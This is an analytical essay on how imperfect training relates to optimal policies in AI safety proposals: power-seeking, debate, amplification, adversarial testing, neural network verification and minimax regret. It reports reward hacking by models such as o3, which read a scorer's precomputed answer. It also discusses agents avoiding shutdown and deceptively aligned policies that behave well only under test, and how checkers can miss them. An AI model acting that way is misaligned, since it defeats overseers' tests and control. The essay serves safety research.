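In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked what a trained agent would do when it first has a chance to avoid shutdown. Many reward functions agree on everything that happened in training. If one of them favours shutdown in the new situation, we can swap its reward for shutdown with its reward for another new state that the agent can keep returning to. For example, suppose shutdown earns 10 points once, the other state earns 0.5 points per step, and γ is 0.9. Staying on is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9), or 5 points, so the agent shuts down. After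 the swap, staying on is worth 100 points and shutdown 0.5, so the agent avoids shutdown. The swap doesn't change the rewards in training, so the training data fit both reward functions equally well, as they did the two policies in CoinRun. The prediction therefore still depends on which goals training is likely to produce.

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) later rejected his own theorems as evidence about such goals. He listed both papers as "irrelevant counting arguments" and wrote that the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers had led him to misdirect thousands of hours. Any goals that training produces needn't be distributed across the possibilities as reward functions are.

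Another researcher had earlier made a related criticism, that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, more like an enormous cheat sheet than a very skilled agent, and that studying it could mislead people about skilled agents. Turner replied at the time that the optimum was a natural place to start, since anyone who relies on training to miss a bad optimum should have a good explanation of why it will. He later said that not listening had been a serious error. He still thought the theorems offered some interesting insight into the goals that a system might use in its internal planning, but not into the reward function.

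I think Turner's criticism works against inferring "training will produce power-seekers" directly from "most rewards favour power". It applies less clearly to systems that people deliberately train to pursue goals, which he excluded from his argument. When a commenter asked about training powerful models for a very long time on varied tasks that reward outcomes, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, though it wasn't obvious to him that it would end in disaster.

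### A glitch that random play never finds

Even in a simple game, the trained policy can differ from the optimal one because exploration misses the best actions. Suppose a glitch awards a million points after an exact sequence of 300 actions, with two options at each step. The optimal policy uses the glitch. Random play produces the right sequence with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰, or about one in 2 × 10⁹⁰. A billion random attempts a second for ten billion years would have less than a one in 10⁶³ chance of finding it.

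Ordinary reinforcement learning updates a policy based on what happened when the policy acted. Since the policy never receives the million points from the glitch, they have no effect on it, and training gives the same result as it would in a game without the glitch. Training may even make the policy less likely to discover the glitch over time, because it tries fewer strange moves once it has found strategies that work.

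A guarantee about what happens eventually doesn't help, because the time needed can be longer than any feasible training run. Turner and Tadepalli conjectured that, under mild conditions, a learning procedure that tends towards power-seeking in the limit will also do so after some finite amount of training. A learner that never stops exploring at random will also find the glitch in finite time, but only after around 10⁹⁰ attempts.

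The result is very different if the game also awards a few points after every tenth correct action. Random play then needs about 1,000 attempts to find each group of ten, and a learner that remembers each group before it looks for the next would complete all thirty groups in about 30,000 attempts. The glitch is equally valuable in both games, so we can't tell from its value alone whether training will find it.

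### Finding an exploit by reasoning

Knowledge can substitute for hints. If an agent has a 90% chance of choosing correctly at each of the 300 steps, it completes the sequence about once in 50 trillion attempts. At 99%, it succeeds about once in 20 attempts. An agent that can work out the sequence in advance may need only one attempt.

Language models begin reinforcement learning already knowing a lot about software, including how tests and scoring programs usually work. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the safety organisation METR described a task in which OpenAI's o3 model had to make a program run faster. The model instead searched the running scoring software, found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, and returned it. Random edits to the program would almost never have done this. In the 2025 experiments by Baker and colleagues, models sometimes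 wrote that they intended to cheat before doing so. It is hard to explain this, or the days that the Hugging Face agents spent on their scorer in 2026, as blind trial and error.

Once a model has reasoned its way to an exploit during training, the reward can strengthen whatever led to it. The model then relies much less on chance to find the exploit again, and may become more inclined to look for others.

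This makes the optimal policy a better guide to current models than it was to DQN, but only for exploits that a model has some means of discovering. A model may be able to deduce all 300 actions if the glitch comes from an error in code it can read, but reasoning is no better than guessing if the sequence is a random password that appears nowhere the model can look. Opt finds the exploit in both cases. These incidents show that a model can find an exploit that simple exploration would have missed, so developers can no longer dismiss an exploit just because it is hard to find by chance. They don't show that a model found the best available exploit.

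### Debates in which nobody can find the flaw

Weak optimisation keeps the policy from doing harm in the glitch example, but it can cause debate, a proposed method for supervising AI, to fail. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, with a reward for whichever one convinces the judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

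Suppose a dishonest debater gives a false total for a list of a million numbers. The honest debater asks for the totals of the two halves. Either these don't add up to the claimed total, which the judge can see, or at least one of them is wrong. The honest debater points to a wrong half and asks for the totals of its halves. After 20 rounds they reach a single number, which the judge can look up. The judge reaches the right verdict after checking only a tiny part of the list.

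Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play optimally, a judge who can only check short, simple steps can decide any question in the complexity class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Christiano similarly hoped that a debate of n rounds between perfect debaters would be at least as well informed as any fast computation with n − 1 rounds of alternation, meaning moves and countermoves. He thought even an ideal debate would have to limit what the judge sees, because people are likely to behave badly when they face arbitrarily complicated inputs.

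The honest debater in the example has to know which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, described "obfuscated arguments", in which neither debater knows which step is wrong. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a 600-digit number is prime because none of ten ranges of smaller numbers contains a factor. The honest debater can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. To win by the usual rules, the honest debater has to name the range that contains one, and for a well-chosen number nobody knows a practical way to do that. If it guesses, it will probably pick a range with no factors, and the judge will see it object to a true step.

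Here the honest debater could show the judge the test instead, but a harder question may have no comparable test. The honest debater also can't win by saying that there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is sound. A perfect debater would find the factor, so the theorem about optimal play is still correct. But the theorem does not cover how much computation the honest debater needs, and the dishonest debater needs very little to make the obfuscated argument.

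Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*:

1. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. An estimator gives each smaller claim a probability.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

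In the factoring example, the estimator doesn't have to find the flawed step. If it knows that one of the ten ranges contains a factor, it can assign a probability of 0.9 to each claim of "no factor here" and a probability near zero to the claim that the number is prime. To beat it, the prover has to pick out an estimate that is wrong in a known direction, which it can't do reliably without knowing where the factor is.

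The protocol is meant to let an honest debater win with about as much computation as its opponent has, which is far less than optimal play may require. But it requires stability, which means that small errors in the estimates must not change the conclusion much. Suppose an honest argument has 1,000 independent steps, all true and all necessary. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 0.999, the probability for the whole argument is only 37%, yet the prover can hardly object to any single estimate. An honest prover therefore needs an argument whose conclusion stays probable despite small doubts about its steps, and it isn't known whether every important question has one. Training also still has to produce debaters that play well. The honest strategy needs less computation under this protocol, which should make it easier to learn, but this doesn't prove that debaters will learn it.

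### Scoring a policy with its predecessor

Iterated amplification relies on local search's advantage over Opt, which is that the current policy can help score the next one. A person answers a hard question by breaking it into easier ones for the current model to answer. Training then teaches the model to give the person's final answer directly, and the improved model helps with even harder questions.

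For example, suppose a model can add two numbers. To add four, a person can split them into pairs, ask the model for each total, and add the results. Once the model has learned to add four numbers itself, the person can use it to add eight, and so on. After ten rounds, the model can add 2,048 numbers at once, although the person has only ever split a list and added two totals.

As paulfchristiano explained to Wei Dai, developers could always use the current model to compute the rewards, take one gradient step, and repeat. They wouldn't need to keep separate versions of the model.

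Opt can't do this in one call because it needs the complete scoring program, U, before the search begins, when there is no current policy. U could use each candidate's own answers to help score it, but this is risky. Suppose 1% of the test lists contain two numbers, and a person checks those totals. The other 99% contain four numbers, and U checks whether the candidate's total equals the sum of the candidate's own answers for the two pairs. A candidate that adds pairs perfectly and gets 90% of the longer lists right scores 90.1%. A candidate that always answers 0 scores at least 99%, because its total for every longer list matches the sum of its answers for the pairs. Unless another candidate scores even higher, Opt returns the one that always answers 0. In iterated amplification, the totals for the pairs come from the current policy, which can already add pairs, so a new policy gains almost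 nothing by answering 0.

Debate is also hard to fit into a single call. The best opening statement depends on the best reply, which depends on the best answer to that reply, so U would have to run its own search to score an opening statement. In complexity theory, Opt solves problems in NP, where a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, while amplification and debate correspond to harder classes. Calling Opt again for every round would make the system uncompetitive.

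Local search keeps its advantage only while the current policy remains good at scoring answers. Dai asked how anyone could know that an update which improves the model's answers won't make it worse at scoring. If our model started to make mistakes with pairs, for example, its training targets for longer lists would be wrong too. Christiano proposed training on both, for instance by giving half the weight to the main task and half to the smaller questions that come up in scoring. He accepted that the model might sometimes get worse at one of them. He also saw two further difficulties: the smaller questions keep changing as the model changes, and learning both tasks must not be much harder than learning the main one.

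### When a guarantee survives imperfect training

A guarantee that holds for perfect optimisers also holds for imperfect ones if training comes close enough to the optimum. Let V be the score of the best safe policy, and suppose every unsafe policy scores at most V − m. If training produces a policy that scores at least V − d, where d is smaller than m, that policy must be safe. In the example at the start of this section, m is 10, so any policy that scores more than 90 is honest.

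To use this rule, developers need an upper limit on d, which they have if they know the highest possible score. For example, a program that passes 97 of 100 tests is at most three tests short of the best. But when the reward is open-ended, a long period without improvement may mean either that training has reached the optimum or only that it has stopped finding anything better. The players of the game with the glitch would have no sign that they were almost a million points short.

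Developers also need a margin, m, that covers every unsafe policy, including ones that exploit a flaw in the scoring. The reporter in the diamond example has no such margin once people mislabel some of the training questions, so getting closer to the optimum makes things worse.

An argument that a system is safe because training won't find the harmful optimum may likewise be correct for a particular learner, such as DQN, which couldn't leave the first room. But it has to be checked again whenever the learner explores better, has more prior knowledge or receives new hints, and developers make these changes to improve their systems. If a design is safe at the optimum, better search doesn't make that optimum unsafe, but the policies that training passes through on the way still need a separate safety argument.

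Even a good design may have a very small margin. Suppose each input earns between 0 and 1 point, and a policy behaves perfectly except on one input in a million. Its average score is at most 0.000001 below the maximum. If U scores every input exactly, Opt will return a policy that never misbehaves instead. A training process that gets within 1% of the best average score could easily return the flawed policy, and the score would give the developers no reason to suspect a problem.

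## How hard is it to find an input on which a policy misbehaves?

When a policy's flaw is too rare to show in its score, Christiano's third claim offers another way to catch it, which is to take the finished policy and search for the bad input itself. The search needs a checker, a program B that takes a policy π and an input x and returns 1 if π misbehaves on x and 0 if it doesn't. The task is then to find

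x* = argmax B(π, x), over all x in {0,1}ᵏ,

where k is the length of an input in bits. The policy stays fixed and only the input varies.

### One bad input in a trillion

Suppose an input has 40 bits, like the heater's history of twenty readings, and the policy misbehaves on exactly one of the 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible inputs. A tester who tries a million random inputs finds it with probability 10⁶/2⁴⁰, or about 9 in 10 million. For an even chance of finding it, the tester would need about 760 billion tries, which would take 24 years at a millisecond each. Opt finds it with as much computation as 40 evaluations take.

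Opt is just as useful when the policy is safe. It always returns an input with the highest score, and one more run of B shows whether that input is harmful. If B gives it 0, then B gives 0 to every input. So 41 evaluations are enough to tell whether any of a trillion inputs is harmful, whereas a million harmless random samples leave nearly all of them untested.

A local search would work poorly on this B, because every harmless input scores 0 and there is no slope to follow. Practical methods therefore use a graded score. If the controller switches the heater on whenever an internal number rises above zero, a hot-room history that brings the number to −0.5 is a better starting point than one that leaves it at −3. But the search can still get stuck at a local peak below zero even if a bad input exists elsewhere.

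### Rejecting a bad policy is easier than finding a good one

Commenting on Christiano's post, the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris pointed out that Opt can find the worst input for a given policy, but can't directly search for a policy whose worst input is harmless. U would have to call Opt to score each candidate by its worst input, and U has to be an ordinary program that runs without Opt.

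Suppose policies have 20 bits and inputs have 40. If U could call Opt, finding a safe policy would take 20 × 40 = 800 evaluations of B. Since it can't, a designer could call Opt on each of the roughly one million policies, which would take about 42 million evaluations. That is feasible for 20 bits, but not for a useful policy, which may have millions of bits.

If B runs quickly, the question "Is there an input on which π misbehaves?" is in the complexity class NP, because a bad input proves that the answer is "yes" and a computer can check that proof quickly. The opposite question, "Is π harmless on every input?", is in coNP, because the same bad input proves that the answer is "no".

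Σ2P ("sigma-two-P") contains questions of the form "Is there a y such that, for all z, some easily checked condition holds?" An example is "Is there a policy such that, for all inputs, B returns 0?" Someone who receives the policy still has to answer a coNP question to confirm it is safe. Most researchers believe Σ2P contains harder problems than NP does, but nobody has proved it.

Shlegeris concluded that developers could still build a system that at worst does nothing, instead of something dangerous. They would obtain a policy by any method, use Opt to look for an input on which it misbehaves, and refuse to run the policy if Opt finds one. This is safe if B is right, but a developer who has to reject every policy has nothing that can compete with Christiano's benchmark.

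Wei Dai compared these tasks with work on ciphers. Finding a flaw in a cipher is an NP problem, and individual researchers do it. Designing a fast cipher with no flaws is a Σ2P problem, and it takes government-sponsored contests involving the whole field. Dai put designing an aligned AI in Σ2P too. Christiano replied that NP problems aren't obviously easier in practice than Σ2P problems. Both classes contain problems that nobody can solve, so solving a problem from either class relies on extra structure in that problem.

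### Retraining on each bad input

A designer can work towards a safe policy by alternating between the two searches:

1. Call Opt to find the policy with the highest reward among those that behave well on every input in a list. The list starts empty.
2. Call Opt to find an input on which this policy misbehaves.
3. If there is none, stop. Otherwise, add the input to the list and go back to step 1.

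Suppose training scores the three-bit heater controller only when the temperature is mild, and rewards it for staying off. Four policies tie for the highest reward: 000, 001, 100 and 101. B objects if the controller heats a warm room or leaves a cold one unheated. If Opt first returns 001, the second search finds the input "warm", which leaves 000 and 100. If Opt then returns 000, the second search finds "cold", which leaves only 100, a policy with no bad input.

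The loop finishes quickly here because each bad input rules out half of the remaining policies. With finitely many policies it always finishes eventually, since every round rules out at least the policy it just tested. But suppose 2⁴⁰ policies tie for the highest reward and each misbehaves on a different 40-bit input, while one more policy earns the same reward and never misbehaves. Each bad input then rules out only one policy. If Opt breaks ties at random, the loop takes about 550 billion rounds on average. Each round needs two calls to Opt, which is as many as the unaligned benchmark needs in total.

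Adversarial training applies the same idea to neural networks. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, give the standard form, due to Madry and colleagues, for one training picture x with the correct label y:

min over θ of [ max over x′ near x of L(θ, x′, y) ].

θ is the network's weights, x′ is a slightly altered version of the picture, and L measures the network's error. In practice, training takes a few gradient steps on the pixels to raise the error, then a step on the weights to lower it, and repeats. Both are local searches, so the search over pixels may miss the worst picture, in which case the weights may never improve on it.

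Marro and Lombardi proved that, for ReLU networks, the two halves differ in difficulty in the way Shlegeris described. These networks combine sums and multiplication by constants with the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Deciding whether a small change to an input can alter the network's label is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and every other NP problem can be rewritten as a case of it. Deciding whether any choice of weights would make the network robust is Σ2P-complete, even for a single input.

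They think this helps explain why attackers so often defeat new defences. For example, Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation in 2016, the year it was published. However, the proofs are about the worst case and use networks that encode logic problems, so the networks people train in practice could be easier to protect.

The defender can also have the advantage. Marro and Lombardi describe a defence that, after an input arrives, searches for a nearby input that the classifier would label differently. If the search is exact, running the defence is NP-hard, but evading it with a larger change to the input is Σ2P-hard. The defence resembles Shlegeris's rule applied to one input at a time, and it requires a new search for every input.

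### Who writes the checker?

All of this depends on having B. In a comment on Christiano's post, Ofer worried that Opt might return a deceptively aligned program, which would behave well only when it was likely to be under test. Whether the developers could test the program on x would then affect what it does on x.

Christiano thought the search would still work, because it covers any input on which the policy misbehaves, and if there is no such input, there is no problem. He is right as long as x contains everything the policy observes. A policy is a fixed rule, so it responds to the same x in the same way whether x comes from a user or from B. If it misbehaves only on messages with a certain date, the search will try that date. The argument fails if the policy can observe something outside x, such as the speed of the computer, because B might then approve its behaviour on an input where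 it will later misbehave.

Ofer then asked whether "test" meant a single program that could judge the policy's behaviour on any input, and doubted that anyone could write one. Ofer also didn't see how Opt could run the search if human researchers had to judge each case instead. Christiano said he hoped for such a program, but didn't expect people to write most of it by hand. Opt might find it, or the call that produces the policy could also return functions that help assess it. He added that developers who can't recognise bad behaviour on a particular input will also have trouble writing the training objective.

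This last reply shows that the two problems share a difficulty, but it doesn't solve either. Checking whether a controller has heated a hot room is easy, but if the policy's output is a long computer program or a plan for guarding the diamond, B has to recognise sabotage that might fool a person. If B can't tell that a deceptive policy's behaviour on an input is bad, the policy doesn't need to prevent the search from finding that input.

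Even rare mistakes in B matter, because Opt searches so many inputs. Suppose B wrongly flags one harmless input in a billion. Among 2⁴⁰ inputs there are then about 1,100 false alarms and one real failure. If Opt breaks ties at random, the chance that it returns the real failure first is about 1 in 1,100. The designer can exclude each false alarm and call Opt again, but will need about 550 calls on average. Missing a real failure is more dangerous. If B misses the only one and makes no other mistakes, Opt returns a harmless input and the designer wrongly concludes that the policy is safe.

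### Inputs that could never occur

Even with a perfect checker, the search may find a failure that could never happen in practice. Suppose a room's temperature can move by at most one of the four bands between readings. Only about 331 million of the 1.1 trillion histories obey this rule, or one in 3,300. If the policy's bad history is equally likely to be any of the 1.1 trillion, almost certainly no room would produce it. A developer who rejects the controller because of such a history loses one that would have worked.

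One remedy is to write a second program, R(x), which returns 1 if x could really occur and 0 otherwise, and to maximise B(π, x) × R(x). For the heater, R only has to compare neighbouring readings. For a policy that reads email and news, R would need to model what the world could produce. Christiano's benchmark already contains a model of this kind, M, so the search could vary events inside M instead of raw bits, but it would then miss any real situation that M can't produce.

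Researchers who verify neural networks use a smaller version of this idea. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which one network generates a camera image of a vehicle from five numbers. One number sets the distance to the vehicle and the other four control the surroundings. A second network then estimates the distance from the image. The search runs over the five numbers, so it covers only images that the first network can generate, which excludes most random patterns of pixels.

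### Proving that no bad input exists

Formal verification is the closest real counterpart to calling Opt on the inputs of a neural network. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a property the outputs should have. It tries to prove that the property holds throughout the region or to find a counterexample, but it may run out of time before it does either.

Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks and simple linear properties. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) restates the hardness result using boxes, which set a range of allowed values for each number in an input or output. Given an input box and an output box, it is NP-hard to decide whether the network sends any input in the first to an output in the second.

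The reason is that ReLU networks can represent logic puzzles. Let a, b and c each be 1 for true or 0 for false, and take the condition "a or b or not c". The expression

1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A network can add up many such expressions, so that its output reaches the maximum only if every condition holds, and a few more units can detect inputs other than 0 and 1. Finding an input that gives the maximum then solves the puzzle, and nobody knows a method that solves all such puzzles quickly.

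Individual puzzles can still be manageable. The 2026 competition included 100 puzzles with up to 100 variables each. The organisers generated them so that they knew the answers in advance, and four of the tools got all 100 right.

The best tools use a method called branch and bound. Take a network with one input, x, between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

To prove that y is always below 1.5, a simple verifier could proceed as follows:

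1. Work out bounds. Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. This isn't enough for a proof.
2. Split the region into x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.
3. Work out bounds for each part. If x ≥ 0, the second unit gives 0, so y is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, the first unit gives 0, so y is again at most 1. This completes the proof.

If one of the new bounds were still too high, the verifier would split that part again. Verifiers also test individual inputs, and a single violation disproves the claim being checked. For instance, x = 1 is a counterexample to the claim that y is always below 0.9.

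The first bound was loose because it ignored that the two units can't both output 1. The winner of the competition, a tool called α,β-CROWN, uses straight lines as bounds instead. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and shows that y is at most 1, so no split is needed. In larger networks these bounds are still somewhat loose, so the tool has to split on whether particular units are on or off, and twenty undecided units can produce about a million cases.

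### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

| Networks | Parameters | What the verifier had to check | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Two safety conditions in every state of a bounded space | 12 of 12 |
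| Sentence filters | 4,000 | The same label throughout a box around a sentence's paraphrases | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | Correct advice across ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The same label when every pixel may change slightly | 123 of 200 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The same label when between one and all 150,528 pixel values may change | 18 of 18 |

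The methods have become much faster on the collision-warning networks. In the original tests, each problem took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of about two minutes per problem.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all the VGGNet16 problems. Some of those problems allowed only one pixel to change, while transformers contain operations that are harder to bound. The transformer problems also left out images that a simple method could verify or attack. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this set is a weak test for false proofs because most of the known counterexamples had been removed. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other problems.

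Most of these proofs also cover far less than a call to Opt would. A proof that one picture keeps its label under slight noise applies only to that picture. The controller certificates cover a whole space of states, but the space has only two to six dimensions and the networks are tiny.

For the sentence filters, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier, α,β-CROWN, checks only the small network that classifies those numbers. It found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. But a point in a box needn't correspond to any sentence, so some of these failures might never occur.

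Researchers have begun to apply related methods to whole language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether the next token from GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, stays the same within a very small neighbourhood of an input. At one neighbourhood size, the method certified 54% of 50 samples. With a wider safety margin it certified 40%, and tests contradicted none of those certificates. These results are still very far from a proof about every prompt a user could type.

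Exhaustive methods can find bad inputs that gradient-based search misses. One set of 60 problems contained counterexamples that its designers had made hard for gradient-based search to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, while SuperSimple, a basic tool that searches using gradient steps, found none. On ordinary small image classifiers, however, Marro and Lombardi found that the smallest successful change from a pool of seven fast attacks was on average only 2% to 5% larger than the true minimum found by exact search. Fast searches therefore seem to work well on some ordinary small networks, but this is weak evidence about networks in which a person or a training process has hidden the bad inputs.

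The verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. When tools disagreed, Ladner and colleagues ran the claimed counterexample through the network, which is a quick check. A false claim that no counterexample exists is harder to detect, so they hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

### Searching over descriptions of inputs

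Results from cryptography imply that some policies have bad inputs that nobody could find with a feasible amount of computation. Developers also can't write out a future situation if they can't predict its details. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops Christiano's proposal that, in such cases, the adversary should only have to describe a kind of input. For example, the adversary might propose "the user has just given the model control of the company's servers" without writing the messages the model would see.

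The aim is to train a model that always behaves acceptably. Christiano wanted to define "acceptable" so that a model that is always acceptable and earns a high average reward is good enough, and so that requiring acceptable behaviour doesn't make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything useful both count as acceptable, so the requirement is much weaker than good performance on every input.

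An overseer, which may be a person with help from AI, estimates how likely the model is to behave unacceptably in situations that fit the description. Training then penalises the model according to

P(d) × P(unacceptable behaviour | d),

where d is the description and P(d) is the probability that a situation of this kind will come up in use. Suppose control of the servers has a probability of 5%, and the model would abuse it 2% of the time. The product is 0.001. A bizarre situation with a probability of one in a billion contributes at most 0.000000001, even if the model would certainly misbehave in it.

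This weighting also deals with descriptions that assume the failure they are meant to find, such as "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone". Christiano's original version had to exclude such descriptions, because no model could be expected to pass them. With the weighting, they matter only to the extent that such inputs are likely to occur.

The hard part is estimating the second probability, because nobody can run a model on a description. The overseer has to work out from the model's internal structure what it would do. The proposal therefore needs several things to be true:

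- When the overseer judges the risk to be low, it really is low.
- If the risk is high, some description would convince the overseer of this.
- The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
- Training can find a model that the overseer has good reason to approve.

The task is now to find a description of an input instead of the exact input, and to understand the model well enough to judge that description. This may be easier when the input is impossible to write down, but it loses B's main advantage, which was that it could run the policy and look at the result.

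Another difficulty is that the overseer relies on the model it is checking, so if the model becomes deceptive, the overseer's judgement may become unreliable at the same time. One suggestion is to have an earlier version, which the developers still trust, do the checking. If it finds a problem, the developers can use binary search on the saved versions to find where the problem began, then retrain from just before that point. With 1,000 saved versions, the search takes about ten tests. The checks have to be frequent enough that the newer model can't yet deceive the older one.

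## Can knowledge of the reward show where to search?

Most inputs reveal little about which policy training has produced, because every policy with a high reward behaves the same way on them. In CoinRun, the policies "go right" and "get the coin" behave differently only on levels where the coin is away from the right-hand end. A developer who knows what training rewarded can therefore list policies that would have earned the same reward, and test the trained policy on inputs where they act differently.

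### Searching for disagreement

Four of the three-bit heater controllers tied when training scored them only at mild temperatures. Another test at a mild temperature would not distinguish them, but one test in a cold room and one in a warm room would show which of the four the developers have.

For larger policies, Opt could find the useful inputs. Given two policies, let U(x) be 1 if they act differently on x and 0 otherwise. Computing U only requires comparing two outputs, so it doesn't need a checker that recognises bad behaviour, which was the hardest thing to supply when searching for a policy's worst input. A person can then judge the input that Opt returns.

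Opt could also pick the two policies itself, by looking for a pair that both earn the highest reward and differ somewhere. But it would nearly always succeed, because a policy can have a twin that differs on one odd input that training never scored. Learning theory has a way to measure this problem. The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which at least two candidates differ, and an algorithm called CAL, from 1994, asks for correct answers only inside it. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) gives the standard measure of how much this helps, the disagreement coefficient:

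θ = the largest value of D(r) / r, over error rates r above some minimum.

Here D(r) is the share of inputs on which the candidates with an error rate of at most r disagree. Suppose the right rule is to heat below 20 degrees, each candidate heats below some threshold, and temperatures are spread evenly from 0 to 40. Candidates that are wrong on at most 1% of inputs have thresholds between 19.6 and 20.4 degrees. They disagree on only 2% of inputs, so the coefficient is 2 and the search is narrow.

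The earlier example had 2⁴⁰ policies that each misbehave on a different 40-bit input, plus one that never does. Each has almost no error, but on every input one of them disagrees with the rest. The coefficient is therefore 2⁴⁰, and listing the policies doesn't narrow the search at all. A useful list has to leave out most of the policies that fit and keep those that training is fairly likely to produce. The reward isn't enough to decide which to keep, because that depends on the prior.

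### Regret

Another approach doesn't need a list. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the best achievable return minus the return π gets:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. Suppose a coin is worth one point and the policy is "go right". If the coin is at the right-hand end, the regret is 0. If it is on a ledge that the policy runs past, the regret is 1. If walls seal the coin off, no policy can get it, so the regret is 0 again. A search for the level with the lowest reward would rate the sealed coin and the ledge equally, although only the ledge reveals a fault in the policy.

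Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, turned this into a training method:

1. An adversary, which is also a trained network, proposes a level.
2. Two agents play it several times. The protagonist is the policy the developers want, and the antagonist is there for comparison.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. If the antagonist gets the coin at least once and the protagonist gets it in three tries out of ten, the estimate is 0.7.
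4. Training adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to raise this number and the protagonist to lower it. Then the process repeats.

An impossible level has zero regret because both agents fail. As the protagonist masters easy levels, the regret on those levels falls, so the adversary has to propose harder ones. In maze experiments, placing blocks at random rarely produced real walls, and an adversary that minimised the protagonist's reward put the goal out of reach. Agents trained with regret did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random mazes or against the reward-minimising adversary.

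### Does it prevent goal misgeneralisation?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could use regret to find levels that separate the intended goal from a substitute, such as going to a corner. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy can pursue the substitute perfectly there and still do badly on the intended goal.

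Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of the levels are distinguishing, a policy that always pursues the substitute loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may produce it. This only shows that such a policy is possible, because it leaves out the other factors that determine which policy training produces.

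Minimax regret instead selects the policy whose worst regret on any level is smallest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of optimal on this objective earns within ε of the best return on any mix of levels. This is because a policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every level, and so on every mix of them.

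Training to within 1% of minimax regret would rule out the policy that fails on one input in a million, if it loses a whole point on that input. The failure barely lowers the policy's average score, but it makes its worst regret 1. The guarantee requires an adversary that finds the worst level. If the adversary's choice can fall short of the worst regret by η, the limit rises from ε to ε + η. The guarantee also weakens if the policy can't see everything about the level.

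The experiments adapted three of the games that Langosco and colleagues had used, as mazes on a 13 by 13 grid:

- A mouse looked for cheese, which was usually in the top left corner.
- The cheese was usually on a dish, and the mouse could learn to go to the dish instead.
- The mouse opened chests with keys. There were usually three keys and ten chests, but distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests.

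The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and ordinary training sampled them at that rate. Two regret methods stored high-regret levels and trained on those. One could only reuse levels it had sampled, while the other also made edited copies. To estimate regret, the researchers used either the highest return seen so far on the level or the exact answer from a maze-solving program as the best possible return.

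Agents given ordinary training pursued the substitute until about 10% of levels were distinguishing in the corner and chest mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. The method with edited copies and exact regret did well at every share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Longer training didn't make up the difference. In the dish maze, ordinary training at the lower shares did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret methods did after 200 million.

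The result also depended on the prior. In the dish maze, the researchers repeated the dish's position six times in the mouse's input but gave the cheese's position only once. When both appeared once, even ordinary training was fairly robust.

Another adversary lowered the mouse's reward instead of raising its regret. In the corner maze, it filled about 80% of its store with impossible levels for most training mixes, whereas about 18% of ordinary levels are impossible. The resulting mice weren't competent at any kind of level.

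### Where regret leads the search astray

The results were much worse when the methods had to estimate the best possible return from experience. With these estimates, the method with edited copies did worse than ordinary training in the chest maze. Distinguishing levels had few chests, so the mouse rarely got a high return there by luck, and the highest return seen so far was below the best possible. The adversary's estimates of regret on these levels were therefore low.

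Real tasks rarely come with a program that computes the best possible return, so regret usually has to be estimated. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports that existing estimates fail to identify the most difficult levels, and proposes one that works better. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that the adversary may concentrate on levels where the agent fails by chance, or overlook levels the agent could learn from.

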